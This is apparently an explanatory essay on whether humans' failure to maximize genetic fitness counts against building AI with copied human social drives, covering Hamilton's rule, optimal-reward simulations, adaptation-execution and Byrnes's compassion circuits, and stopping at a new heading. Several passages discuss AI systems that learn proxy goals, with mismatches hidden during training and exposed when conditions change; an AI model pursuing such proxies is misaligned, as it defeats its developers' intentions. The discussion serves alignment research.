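# Does humans' failure to maximize genetic fitness count against copying the drives that produce human values?

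## The proposal to copy human drives and the objection from fitness

Natural selection makes heritable traits more or less common according to how many offspring their bearers leave. It produced the human brain, along with innate drives such as hunger, lust, curiosity and fondness for children. But people do not try to leave as many descendants as they can. They use contraception, adopt unrelated children and take vows of celibacy, all of which Discover magazine has cited as evidence against the old idea that the brain is a fitness maximizer.

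Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, draw opposite lessons from this. Some want to give an AI innate drives modelled on human ones, so that it learns human-like values. Others answer that natural selection gave humans drives that promoted genetic fitness, yet humans are largely indifferent to fitness itself. Which side is right depends on exactly why natural selection produced people who, like the celibate monk, don't maximize their fitness.

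### Genetic fitness

Genetic fitness is how much a genotype (an organism's set of gene variants) is expected to contribute to later generations. The simplest measure is the expected number of offspring. A trait spreads when organisms with it have more offspring than the population average.

Counting only an organism's own offspring leaves some odd cases. Honey bee workers, to take one from Hannah Rubin (2024), in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, gather pollen to feed their mother's larvae and never have young themselves. In 1964 the biologist Bill Hamilton introduced a different way of counting, inclusive fitness, to deal with such behaviour. It credits an organism with the offspring it causes, whoever has them. Take away the offspring it owes to help from others, then add the effects it has on others' offspring, each weighted by how closely related the two are. (Writers on AI usually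 say "inclusive genetic fitness" and mean this.) The result is Hamilton's rule, by which selection favours a social behaviour when

*rB* > *C*

where *C* is the cost to the actor in expected offspring, *B* is the benefit to the recipient in the same unit, and *r* is their relatedness. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had the gist of it earlier, in a joke about laying down one's life for two brothers or eight cousins. Those are the break-even numbers if a brother counts for a half and a cousin for an eighth.

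Rubin defines relatedness relative to the population, as how much more likely a carrier of the trait is than a non-carrier to have another carrier as its partner. This differs from the share of genes two animals have in common. Suppose a helper loses 1 offspring by helping and its partner gains 2 (*B*), and that helpers meet other helpers 80% of the time while non-helpers meet helpers only 20% of the time. Then *r* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and *rB* is 1.2, which exceeds the 1 offspring lost, so helping spreads. Counting offspring directly gives the same result, since a helper gains 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and loses 1, for a net gain of 0.6, while a non-helper gains 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 and loses nothing. If partners meet at random instead, *r* is zero. Both kinds then receive the same help, but only helpers lose offspring by giving it, so helping dies out.

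The rule has no term for what the animal wants. Biologists call a behaviour altruistic when it lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's, and, as Rubin stresses, they imply nothing about morality or intention. A stunted cotton hybrid counts as an altruist in this sense because it leaves no offspring and so takes no room from its parent species, even though cotton doesn't want anything. Fitness describes results, not what happens inside an animal to produce them.

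### Drives, values and the three links

Innate drives are the reward and aversion signals that the genome builds before any learning, such as hunger or pleasure at a friend's pleasure. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has spent years studying where they sit in the brain. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes divides the brain into a part that starts out random and learns (the cortex and striatum, among others) and a part whose logic the genes specify (the hypothalamus and brainstem). Byrnes places the social instincts in the second part and thinks they help produce compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of justice. This is a hypothesis, and *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic essay for lay readers in Asterisk, says that nobody has come near to validating it in detail.

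Learned values are what a person comes to want and care about as their innate drives guide their learning in a particular environment. A learned value can differ greatly from the drive behind it. Asterisk gives the example of someone who makes a mistake in front of an admired scientist and feels ashamed. The hardwired part of the brain has no concept of a scientist or of admiration. On Byrnes's account, it produces the unpleasant feeling, and the person has to learn to connect that feeling to the situation.

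The value generator has two necessary parts, the innate drives and the learning process that turns experience into learned values. A wolf cub raised in a loving human household gets a good deal of human experience but still develops a wolf's values.

With these terms, the path from natural selection to a person's family size has three links:

1. Selection shapes drives. Genotypes whose drives led to more surviving offspring and kin became more common.
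2. Drives plus experience shape values.
3. Values plus circumstances shape reproduction. What people want, given the options in front of them, largely settles how many children they have.

For most of history, people's drives gave rise to values, and acting on those values led them to have descendants. That process now often fails to produce descendants, and the dispute over copying human drives is about which step failed.

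The failure may lie in the step from selection to drives. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why evolution gave people any motive except genetic fitness, since human brains can grasp how an act leads to grandchildren. Part of the answer is that a reward for reproducing would come too late to teach a young animal anything. Selection favoured proxies instead. A proxy is something pursued that goes together with the target only under certain conditions. The target is the result by which we judge a choice of drives: fitness for selection, and humanlike values for an AI developer who copies human drives. If the failure does lie in this step, the lesson applies to anyone who picks drives to get some further result.

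An unreliable link between drives and values would be a stronger objection to copying human drives than humans' failure to maximize fitness. If the same drives produced people with wildly different values depending on small accidents of upbringing, installing those drives in a machine would do little to determine its values.

The break may instead come at the end, between values and reproduction. An environment shift is a change in surroundings or options large enough that old drives lead to new results. Reliable contraception is an obvious candidate, since it could cut the birth rate without changing what anyone wanted. People's values might then be much as they always were, and the worry for an AI would be what its values lead to once its own options change. There could also be more than one break.

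### The copying proposal

The case for learning from people starts with the fact that some minds already care about others. A physical process turns a baby into an adult who worries about friends, or dogs. That process works at least some of the time, and it has an explanation, though nobody can give it yet. In 2022 some alignment researchers began urging their colleagues to study this process before inventing mechanisms of their own. They hoped to understand it well enough to choose which values it produces. They did not want simply to scale up a human being. Nor were they proposing to rerun evolution; the builders of the first aeroplanes learned from birds without having to evolve any.

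Byrnes has come closest to turning the idea into something a programmer could write, under the name of the "social-instinct" path. It is meant for "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical AI with general intelligence that learns by reinforcement learning, roughly as Byrnes thinks the brain does. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things out, and a numerical reward strengthens whatever led to high scores. The programmers must supply the formula for the reward. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes calls the choice of formula by far the most important place to intervene, and treats innate drives as the human version of the reward formula. Byrnes therefore proposes to find out how the drives behind human kindness work, write something like them into the formula, and give the AI suitable experience to learn from.

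The alternative is to decide what the AI should want and train it directly toward that. Byrnes is currently much more pessimistic about this route. If developers instead gave the AI human-like social instincts, they might not know its particular goals in advance. Their confidence would have to come from understanding the process that produces those goals, much as one may trust a well-brought-up stranger without knowing the stranger's particular desires.

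Another argument for copying human drives is that we have nothing to lose by it. Byrnes reasons that if people can act in ways that lead to a good future, then sufficiently humanlike AIs probably can too, and if people cannot, the future is lost whatever anyone builds. This is fair, but it depends mainly on the AIs being humanlike enough, and Byrnes describes the question of what code would produce good motives as unsolved.

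"Copying" is meant loosely here. Byrnes calls human social instincts a "jumping-off point" and warns that "we should not be slavishly copying human social instincts into AGIs". One reason is that those instincts have only operated in human bodies and cultures, at human speed, and may behave differently elsewhere. Another is that some of them are bad. Few people would want a powerful machine with bloodlust or a craving for status, so the plan already involves leaving some drives out. Asterisk's essay likewise favours emulating the way the brain teaches itself over copying the brain exactly, and adds that even a perfect understanding of how human brains steer their learning might not carry over to a superintelligence. The essay also grants that Byrnes's model has little to offer AI safety if large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, can reach general intelligence without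 becoming more like brains.

Others besides Byrnes are interested in the general idea. *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), published in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, recommends biological brains as a model for AI safety because a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system. That claim is about drives governing thought, whereas the critics ask whether the drives also serve the process that shaped them.

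### The objection, the reply and two readings

Yudkowsky stated the objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Selection optimized human ancestors very strictly for one simple thing, yet "Humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness". This is, in Yudkowsky's view, the only known case of an optimization process producing a general intelligence. He sees deep reasons to expect the same result again, because a mind trained hard on an exact score comes to want something else, which matched the score only under the conditions of training. The mismatch can also stay hidden for a long time. In humans it stayed hidden after the arrival of farming and was exposed by contraception and much other technology, which came too quickly for selection to correct it. Yudkowsky was writing about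 AI training in general, but the objection extends fairly easily to copied drives. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI developers to natural selection. Selection favoured a taste for sugar because sweet food tended to be nourishing, and people now eat junk food. On this view, a developer who installs a drive because it ought to lead to kindness is relying on a similar link, which may also fail.

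Proponents reply that they want an AI to have human values, not to maximize genetic fitness, and that human drives together with human learning have produced those values in billions of people. Only someone who planned to rerun evolution would need to worry that human values look nothing like fitness, or that no observer of early evolution could have predicted them. Proponents would instead copy the drives that evolution has already produced. They even see the failure to maximize fitness as an advantage, since a species that cared only about spreading its genes would be a poor model for a machine meant to care about people. Both sides agree that human values are worth having, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider love, friendship and beauty no less precious for being by-products.

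The objection and the reply rest on two ways of reading the human case, and a couple who adopt a stranger's baby can illustrate both. By Hamilton's rule the adoption is a loss, because the couple's relatedness to the child is about zero and so no benefit to the child can outweigh any loss to their own reproduction. They may spend twenty years of work and money on raising the child.

On the design reading, the human case shows that evolution selected drives because they served genetic fitness, yet produced minds that do not pursue it. Tenderness towards small children presumably spread because the children nearby were mostly kin. Adoptive parents feel the same tenderness towards children who carry other people's genes, and they don't feel that anything has gone wrong.

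On the reproduction reading, the human case is evidence that a known set of drives repeatedly produces recognizably human values. The adoptive parents love the baby and lie awake when it is ill, as other parents do, so they count as another case in which human drives succeeded in producing parental love.

The two readings rest on the same facts about the family but differ over whether to judge the outcome by descendants or by love. Each reading partly fits an AI developer who copies human drives. The developer picks drives to get a result, as in the design reading, but takes them from a species in which they have already produced that result.

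## Why natural selection produced drives that do not aim at fitness

Human brains reward food, company and sex with pleasure, whether or not any descendants follow. In simulations, an animal that cares only about its descendants often does worse than one easily distracted by ripe fruit, even though we might expect it to leave more descendants.

### Choosing a reward for a learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the puzzle into a problem that a computer can work on. They kept two scores apart. Reward is the signal that an agent (here, a simulated animal) receives from moment to moment and learns from. Fitness is a score that the experimenters calculate for the agent's life, and the agent never learns from it directly. The problem is to find the reward that leads to the highest fitness:

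*r*\* = arg max over *r* of E[*F*(*h*)]

Here *r* is a rule for assigning reward, not the relatedness *r* in Hamilton's rule. An agent that learns under this rule lives out its life in a world drawn at random from some set of worlds. The history *h* is the record of that life, and *F*(*h*) is its fitness. E denotes the average of *F*(*h*) over many such lives, each in a newly drawn world. The optimal reward, *r*\*, is the rule with the highest average. In the terms used so far, *r* stands for the innate drives and *F* for selection's target.

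One candidate rule rewards only fitness, for example by giving 1 for the birth of a child and 0 for everything else. Singh, Lewis and colleagues call this the fitness-based reward in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. The optimal reward does at least as well, because the search for it includes the fitness-based reward. If some other rule does better, selection will favour drives for things other than reproduction.

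In the 2009 paper, another rule did better. The agent lived on a 6 by 6 grid, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. One corner held food and another held water, and these corners changed from one simulated life to the next. The agent could move, eat or drink. Each meal kept it fed for one time step, which added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at every step. To keep eating, the agent had to walk back and forth between the two corners throughout its life of 75,000 steps.

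Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. This one won:

| State of the agent | Fitness gained | Winning reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Fed and thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The first two rows matter most because the agent was rarely fed. Both have the same fitness value, but the winning reward is 0.04 lower when the agent is thirsty. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one also penalized thirst, and the penalty had to be about the right size. When it was too large, agents drank often and ate too little.

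A dislike of thirst helps the agent learn because it rewards drinking immediately. An agent rewarded only for meals could also learn to drink, since it can't eat without drinking. Given unlimited time, the learning method that Singh and colleagues used finds the best behaviour for whatever reward it gets. But the agent has only one life, and to learn that drinking leads to meals, it must repeatedly find water by chance and reach the food before thirst returns.

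A second experiment shows that a drive can be useful even when it encourages behavior that does not immediately add to fitness. Food was kept in closed boxes, and the agent could eat only in the step after it opened one. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent could not gain fitness during that time. The best of about 54,000 rewards made a half-open box less unpleasant to a hungry agent than a shut one. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which an observer might have called play. They were ready when food appeared, while agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

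In both experiments, the reward encoded what was the same in every world (water matters, food comes in boxes), and the agents learned what differed, such as which corner to walk to.

Singh and colleagues found their rewards by trying every candidate on a list, which natural selection cannot do. *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991), by David Ackley and Michael Littman, had already used simulated evolution to do the search. Each simulated creature inherited two small neural networks. One evaluated the creature's situation and stayed fixed for life. The other chose its actions and learned from experience to repeat those that led to better evaluations. Creatures that found enough food and escaped predators bred and passed on their networks with mutations. Nobody specified which evaluations were correct. Populations that both evolved and learned were more likely to survive to the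 end of the simulation than populations that did only one of these. The evaluating network is not quite an innate drive, though. As Singh and colleagues observe, it judged which situations were likely to lead to reward later, which their own agents have to learn.

### Drives as a remedy for ignorance

If drives such as a dislike of thirst make up for what a learner cannot work out, they should become less useful as the learner gets better. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this with a simulated bird in a small maze of three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the bird ate it, another appeared at the end of a different one. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird planned a fixed number of steps ahead, and from the worst starting point it needed to look 8 steps ahead to find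 a worm.

A bird that looked 3 steps ahead and cared only about worms would often see no difference between its options and wander at random. Sorg and colleagues therefore let the reward include a bonus for actions the bird had not taken lately, and searched for the best mixture of worms and novelty at every planning depth from 1 to 7. The bonus helped greatly at these depths, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning. No reward could help at depth 0, where the bird did no planning, and at depth 8 or more the reward for worms alone worked as well as any mixture.

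In another version, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead but could see the worm only when standing on it. With a reward for worms alone, it ate about one worm in every 116,000 steps, far fewer than a bird moving at random, which ate one in 167. With the best mixed reward, which gave novelty nearly seven times the weight of eating, it ate one in 13. A bird that could also remember where it had already looked ate one in 9. So a designer who cared only about worms would still do well to build a bird that was mostly curious. Sorg and colleagues recommend more generally that designers often give limited agents goals that differ from their own.

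Economists reached a similar conclusion by algebra. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people have utility for anything except successful descendants, utility being economists' measure of how much someone wants a thing. In their model an animal can take an option, such as eating some food, or leave it. If it takes the option it succeeds (say, survives long enough to breed) with probability *p*, and if it leaves it, with probability *q*. The animal knows neither number. It has unreliable evidence about both, and must use the same rule to interpret all of it. Call its estimate of the difference δ and the true difference Δ = *p* − *q*. A success is worth 1 to the animal and a failure 0, and the act of eating carries a pleasure *y* of its own. The animal eats whenever *y* + δ is above zero. Selection can adjust *y*, and the value that leads to the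 most successes satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −*y*] = 0

The animal should be undecided when the two options are, on average, equally good. If it already interprets its evidence correctly at that point, the best *y* is zero, and it should eat only to survive and breed. Otherwise, selection favors animals that find eating pleasant or unpleasant in itself.

In one example from Samuelson and Swinkels, an animal sees exactly how good its chances are if it eats. If it goes without, its chances are always one in three, but its evidence about this is pure noise, equally likely to suggest anything from 0 to 1. Let δ be how much better eating looks to the animal. Samuelson and Swinkels calculate that the true advantage of eating is then 1/6 + δ/2 on average. When the two options look equal (δ = 0), eating is better by 1/6, so the animal turns down meals it ought to take. A pleasure of *y* = 1/3 from eating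 corrects this, because the animal is now undecided at δ = −1/3, where the true advantage is 1/6 − 1/6 = 0.

A drive's strength therefore need not be proportional to the importance of what the drive is for. It only has to make up for what the animal misjudges. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it does not need a separate pleasure in courtship. People can choose not to blink for only a few seconds, and Samuelson and Swinkels suggest this is because hardly anyone ever has good information in favour of not blinking.

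Selection can change an animal's tastes more easily than it can give the animal better information. Mutations can fairly easily make an animal like carrots a little more, and selection will keep the change if it works, however complicated the reason. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and everything it does for the body would take vastly more trial and error. An animal also can't find out in one lifetime which nutrients lead to healthy births. Samuelson and Swinkels cite a related argument by the economist Arthur Robson that an animal rewarded only for descendants would have far too few cases to learn from. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, the abstract of a seminar at Simon Fraser University, describes the resulting division of labour, in which a long evolutionary history has established that food is good and the individual knows where the food is.

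### A goal nobody could think of

All this assumes that the animal could have had descendants as its goal. Alex Turner, one of the researchers who in 2022 began urging their colleagues to study how people come to care about things, doubts that human ancestors could have learned to value fitness. On Turner's account, reward strengthens the thoughts that led up to it. A child who thinks of a lollipop, reaches for it and enjoys it becomes more likely to think of lollipops and to act on the thought. This works because children form concepts of lollipops and people early on, as they learn to predict what will happen next. Reward can't strengthen thoughts about genetic fitness in someone who never has them. For selection to get around this, some mutation would have had to make its carriers more likely to think about fitness just when a reward was arriving. Their distant descendants' ability to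 think about fitness would not have helped.

Yudkowsky points out in *Thou Art Godshatter* that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. Even an ancestor who somehow aimed at it would have pursued it badly, because biologists have only recently worked out why favours or showy displays can lead to more offspring.

Turner's argument covers values that people learn. It leaves open whether the genome could have built in the concept of fitness, along with a list of ways to achieve it. Yudkowsky thinks this is possible in principle. A creature built this way would eat fatty food because it knew that doing so usually leads to descendants, and would stop if it learned otherwise. But brains had been learning from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. When that ability evolved, using it to get existing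 rewards, such as more apples, took only a small change. Rebuilding the whole system around fitness would have taken many changes at once, which selection, unlike a programmer, can't make.

Biologists now think about fitness as part of their work, but they don't seem to want it any more than other people do. This fits Turner's account fairly well. Thinking about fitness presumably rewards a biologist with a solved problem or a colleague's praise, and the biologist comes to value those.

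A similar restriction applies to the innate drives, because the genome can attach reward only to something that a nervous system can detect. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, gives the example of men's attraction to young women. Selection can only have built a mechanism that responds to visible features that reliably went with age for a very long time, not to age itself. In societies with contraception, Symons adds, women typically keep those features far longer than their ancestors did.

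### Executing old adaptations

Symons criticized anthropologists and biologists who studied human behavior by asking whether it currently increases people's number of descendants. Symons argued that this confuses adaptations with adaptive traits. An adaptation is a trait that selection shaped in the past because of some effect it had, while an adaptive trait is one that helps its bearers reproduce today. The taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it now helps people reproduce.

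The Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, had recently taken up tobacco and cannabis when Symons wrote. About half the men and a third of the women smoked, and it was ruining their health. An Efe smoker might walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day, for a supply that lasted twelve hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and richer Efe men tended to be the ones who got wives. Symons sees the habit as a chance to find out which brain mechanisms the drugs act on. He expects no hidden benefit from it, though a researcher who expects behaviour to be adaptive has to look for one.

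Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, trace the confusion to a habit of speech. People say that the "goal" of evolution is to spread genes, then treat this as the goal of the organism, which in fact "blindly executes the programs it inherits". Their example is incest avoidance. Children of close relatives are more often unhealthy, so selection favoured a way of avoiding such matings. People can't see relatedness, but for most of human history the children they grew up with were usually their kin. The mechanism that evolved seems to use this cue, and reduces sexual interest in anyone a person lived with closely in the first years of life. On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups, and as adults they showed little sexual interest in each other. The mechanism was working as it always had, but it did nothing for their fitness, since they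 were suitable partners.

Tooby and Cosmides later restated the idea by saying that animals carry out the adaptations they have inherited rather than working out what would spread their genes. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* takes up their line and separates the cause of a taste bud from its consequences. Taste buds exist because a long line of ancestors liked sugar, ate apples and had children. For someone in a rich country today, they may lead to too much chocolate, fewer dates and fewer children. The taste bud itself is a sensor connected to circuits that make a person want more of the same, and it contains neither the cause nor the consequences. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, if taste followed fitness, people with too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

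A system can execute instructions and also maximize something. A chess computer only executes instructions, but it is reasonable to say that it tries to win, because it estimates how good each position is and changes its moves accordingly. Whether a system maximizes a target depends on whether anything inside it tracks that target. Nothing in a taste bud estimates the number of descendants, so its response to sugar stays the same when eating sugar stops improving fitness.

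Selection can favour a drive like this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that eating something sweet raised human ancestors' fitness by 1 unit in 90% of cases and lowered it by 1 unit in the other 10%. A drive to eat sweet things was then worth 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8 on average, while ignoring sweetness was worth 0, so the drive spread. If shops then fill with sweets, and eating something sweet helps in only 20% of cases and harms in 80%, the same drive is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average.

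Selection depends on the size of each effect as well as its frequency, so Tooby and Cosmides define the environment to which a species is adapted as a statistical composite of past conditions, weighted by their frequency and their consequences for fitness. If the harmful 10% of sweet foods had been poisonous enough to reduce fitness by 10 units each, the average effect would have been 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, and selection would have worked against a taste for sweetness even though sweet foods were beneficial nine times out of ten.

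A more discriminating drive, which led people to eat sweet things only when doing so helped, would have been better in both settings. But for our ancestors it would have been worth 0.9 instead of 0.8, so if the extra senses and brain tissue reduced fitness by more than 0.1, selection would have kept the cruder drive. In the world of shops, the discriminating drive is worth 0.2 and the cruder one −0.6, a difference of 0.8. But people already had the cruder drive by then, and selection had never acted in the conditions where a better one would have been most valuable.

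### A failure, or the best selection could do?

Biologists dispute whether selection maximizes anything (Paternotte 2020, *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*). But if the measure is fitness in ancestral conditions, drives for other things were not a failure. In the simulations, an agent rewarded only for fitness achieved less of it over its lifetime than one also penalized for thirst or rewarded for opening boxes. An early human who cared only about descendants but knew nothing of nutrition or heredity would probably have fared similarly.

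Some drives that seem faulty may have helped our ancestors reproduce. Many people will eat cashews from a bowl in front of them and be glad if someone takes the bowl away. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that this kind of inner conflict can raise fitness and need not come from a mismatch between ancestral and modern life. A hunter may judge the dangers of a particular hunt quite well but the risk of famine next year very badly. Such a hunter does better if judgement decides whether to go hunting but an urge to eat overrides it when food is already within reach.

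This doesn't show that human drives were the best possible. Singh and colleagues searched a short list of rewards for a tiny world, and found that fitness itself is often not the best reward for a limited learner. Nobody has run that search for human beings, so we don't know how close selection came to the best set of drives. Yudkowsky argues that humans don't pursue fitness because "evolution is stupid in an absolute sense", and that a human engineer would have done the job differently. That is compatible with selection having done about as well as small mutations allowed, and drives for food and company were a sensible solution within that limit.

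However, these drives suited a kind of learner that no longer exists. Sorg's bird stopped benefiting from curiosity once it could plan 8 steps ahead, and in Samuelson and Swinkels's model an animal that fully understood the world would do strictly better by caring about descendants alone. People today are much closer to that animal than their ancestors were, because they know about heredity and nutrition and can plan decades ahead. The case for giving them so many drives besides caring about descendants has therefore weakened. But they still have those drives, and they have used their new knowledge to get the old rewards without the results that once came with them, as with contraception. The mismatch therefore comes partly from a change in people's understanding, which the usual account omits when it says that the surroundings changed while people stayed the same.

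Selection produced drives that raised fitness on average in the conditions where it was acting, but it did not produce minds that wanted fitness. It could favour such minds only where wanting fitness led to more descendants than wanting food and company did. A developer who tests drives for kindness could likewise end up with one that responds to a cue that only happened to accompany kindness in the tests, and good average results would not reveal the difference.

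The missing-concept argument applies less easily to caring about other people. Fitness is an abstraction that none of our ancestors had thought of and no sense organ can detect, whereas other people are among the first things a child learns to recognize and think about. So the fact that human drives never led anyone to value fitness is weak evidence about whether they can lead a learner to care about people.

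## How innate drives become human values, and how consistently

Children learn to recognize other people early, but they could do so without caring how those people feel. To care, a child has to find some thoughts about people pleasant and others painful. The copying proposal needs this step to work and to produce similar results in different learners.

### Linking a built-in signal to a learned concept

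Suppose Rita makes a remark about politics, and a man listening feels stung because he realizes she thinks he is stupid. Byrnes uses a case like this in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022) to ask what triggers the feeling. The man understands the remark through a pattern of activity in his cortex, made up of concepts he has learned during his life, including Rita, politics and the way people hint at things. The circuit that produces the sting is in his hypothalamus or brainstem, and his genes specified it before he met Rita. They can't have wired it to the neurons that represent her insult, because the genome doesn't determine which neurons those will be. Learning alone can't explain the connection either, because something has to supply the signal that shows his brain when a guess was right.

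Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem. Turner considered whether genes could solve it by building a circuit that checks the part of the brain where the concept of a person usually forms. But the brains of people blind from birth develop a very different layout, so the circuit would check the wrong place, and blind people would lose whatever concern for others it normally produced. In 2022 Turner put the chance that genes can access several concepts of this kind at about 4%. By late 2024 Turner had raised the estimate to 30%, because researchers had found a way to steer what an artificial network learns into chosen parts of the network.

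A developer who copies human drives faces the same obstacle if the AI learns its concepts from scratch. The developer has to write the reward formula before training starts, when nobody can know where in the network the concept of a person will end up.

Byrnes's simplest sketch of a solution is about how goslings learn to follow their mother. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a crude detector in the gosling's brain fires when something roughly mother-like comes into view. Another circuit learns what the gosling is seeing at those moments, then permanently stops learning. From then on, it responds to that particular goose. Genes determine where this circuit sends its output, so other innate circuits can use the signal to reward staying close to her. The detector is so crude that a gosling without a mother will follow a boot or a box. The method works because, in nature, the object in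 front of a newly hatched gosling is almost always its mother.

### From a crying friend to a wish to help

Byrnes thinks human compassion works along similar lines, with more steps. Take a girl, Mia, whose friend Leo starts to cry.

Mia's brainstem contains detectors for rough signs of another human, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. They respond to patterns far too simple to identify Leo. When one fires, it switches on a signal that Byrnes calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of one's own species) in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. Other circuits learn which of Mia's thoughts tend to accompany this signal. After enough time with Leo, just thinking of him can switch it on, much as someone who fears spiders will jump when told there is one behind them.

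The signal shows only that Mia is thinking of a person. Her hypothalamus also needs some indication of how Leo feels, and it can't interpret tears. In Byrnes's account, that indication comes from a circuit that learned from Mia's own feelings. Whenever she paid attention to her own body, the circuit learned to match her conscious sense of being unhappy to the actual state of being unhappy, in a form the hypothalamus can use. When she notices Leo, her attention to her own body lapses for a fraction of a second, so her sense of what is being felt can fit Leo instead. The circuit now responds to his unhappiness. The person signal is on at the same moment, which marks the unhappiness as someone else's.

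The rest of the circuit turns this into reward. Leaving out a good deal, it amounts to

reward = *g* × *f* × *a* × *p*

where *g* is 1 if the person signal is on and 0 if it is off, *f* is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, *a* is how much seems to be at stake in dealing with this person, and *p* is how pleased the person seems, with negative numbers for displeasure. Say that Leo is a friend who matters a fair amount (*a* = 0.5) and looks as miserable as possible (*p* = −1). Mia then gets a reward of −0.5, which is unpleasant. If he were an enemy, the same tears would give her +0.5. For this reason Byrnes calls it the "compassion / spite circuit".

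Mia learns from this reward as the child in Turner's example learns from a lollipop. If Leo cheers up when she hugs him, the unpleasantness goes away, and she learns to value Leo's happiness, although nothing in her genes refers to him.

The brain keeps learning, so a value like this could easily disappear. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes imagines someone who sees a big spider and closes their eyes. If only the sight of a spider produced a bad feeling, closing one's eyes would end it, and people would soon learn to do that. They don't, Byrnes argues, because the built-in signals also respond to beliefs, so someone who thinks the spider is still there keeps getting real negative reward. In the same way, Mia can feel bad about Leo when he is unhappy at home and she can't see him. The value can also spread to strangers and then to general principles. The idea of preventing the suffering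 of every sentient being tends to appeal to people who consider it, and Byrnes attributes much of that appeal to this circuit.

Researchers disagree about whether compassion needs its own brain circuit. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy is a by-product of learning. A brain that has learned to dislike its own pain will also dislike the pain of others, because the two situations look similar. Byrnes answers in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains are good at attaching different feelings to similar things, as when someone likes feta but dislikes tofu. On this view, a person who was never hurt by other people's injuries would learn to tell them apart from her own and stop wincing at them. If Millidge is right, an AI might acquire empathy without anyone copying human drives. If Byrnes is right, the developer has to get a specific mechanism working.

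Byrnes is more confident about some parts of that machinery than others. Byrnes regards the innate detectors and the circuits that learn to predict them as settled, and feels "pretty good" about the lapse of attention, but calls the compassion circuit speculative and "oversimplified at best". Byrnes does not know where the neurons for friend and enemy are, though a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain might help find them.

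Experiments with animals and people are consistent with this account but don't test it closely. Rats will free another rat from a restraint, but only if they feel friendly towards it. Byrnes concedes that something simpler could explain this, such as an innate liking for the squeaks of a happy rat. In an experiment at the University of Southern California, participants came to care more about someone whose joy had coincided with the participants' own rewards, and they still did after the rewards stopped. This supports the idea that people learn whom to care about from what they find rewarding, but it doesn't identify the circuit responsible. Byrnes also expects people to lose a desire once it stops predicting reward, so it would be useful to know whether the effect lasts for months or only for the rest of the session.

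### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes names the circuit's rewards differently depending on the situation. Sympathy Reward is the pleasure people get when a friend or someone they admire seems happy, and the displeasure they get when that person seems to be suffering. Approval Reward is the pleasure or displeasure they get when such a person seems to feel good or bad about them. Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward apply to dealings with enemies.

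Byrnes thinks that, because of timing, the circuit can make Mia want Leo's approval without extra machinery, even though it can't detect what his feelings are about. When Leo looks Mia in the eye, her detectors respond strongly, and at that moment he is usually thinking about her. His feelings therefore affect her most when they are about her, and she learns to want him to be pleased with her. She can also get a faint version of the reward by imagining his approval, and Byrnes traces pride to this. Wanting credit, wanting status and following norms would all come from the same source.

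The philosophy paper *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* makes the related argument, without the neuroscience, that from early in human history people passed on norms by rewarding some behaviour with approval and punishing other behaviour with disapproval.

If so, the same drive should lead to different values in different places. Approval Reward makes people want what their friends and idols admire, which could be honesty, ruthlessness or skateboarding skill. Thirteen-year-olds copy the tastes of seventeen-year-olds rather than those of forty-year-olds. A developer who gave an AI this drive could be fairly confident that it would want somebody's approval, but what it did to get it would depend on whom it admired.

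Sympathy Reward doesn't always lead to kindness either. Leo's tears make Mia feel bad, and she can end the feeling by comforting him or by looking away and thinking about something else. She could also persuade herself that he is fine, that he doesn't matter or that he deserves it. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that part of the reason is Approval Reward, because people like to think of themselves as someone others would admire for being compassionate.

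If Byrnes is right, people everywhere should care about some other people and about what those people think of them. They should differ much more in whom they care about and what earns those people's respect.

### What sixty societies call good

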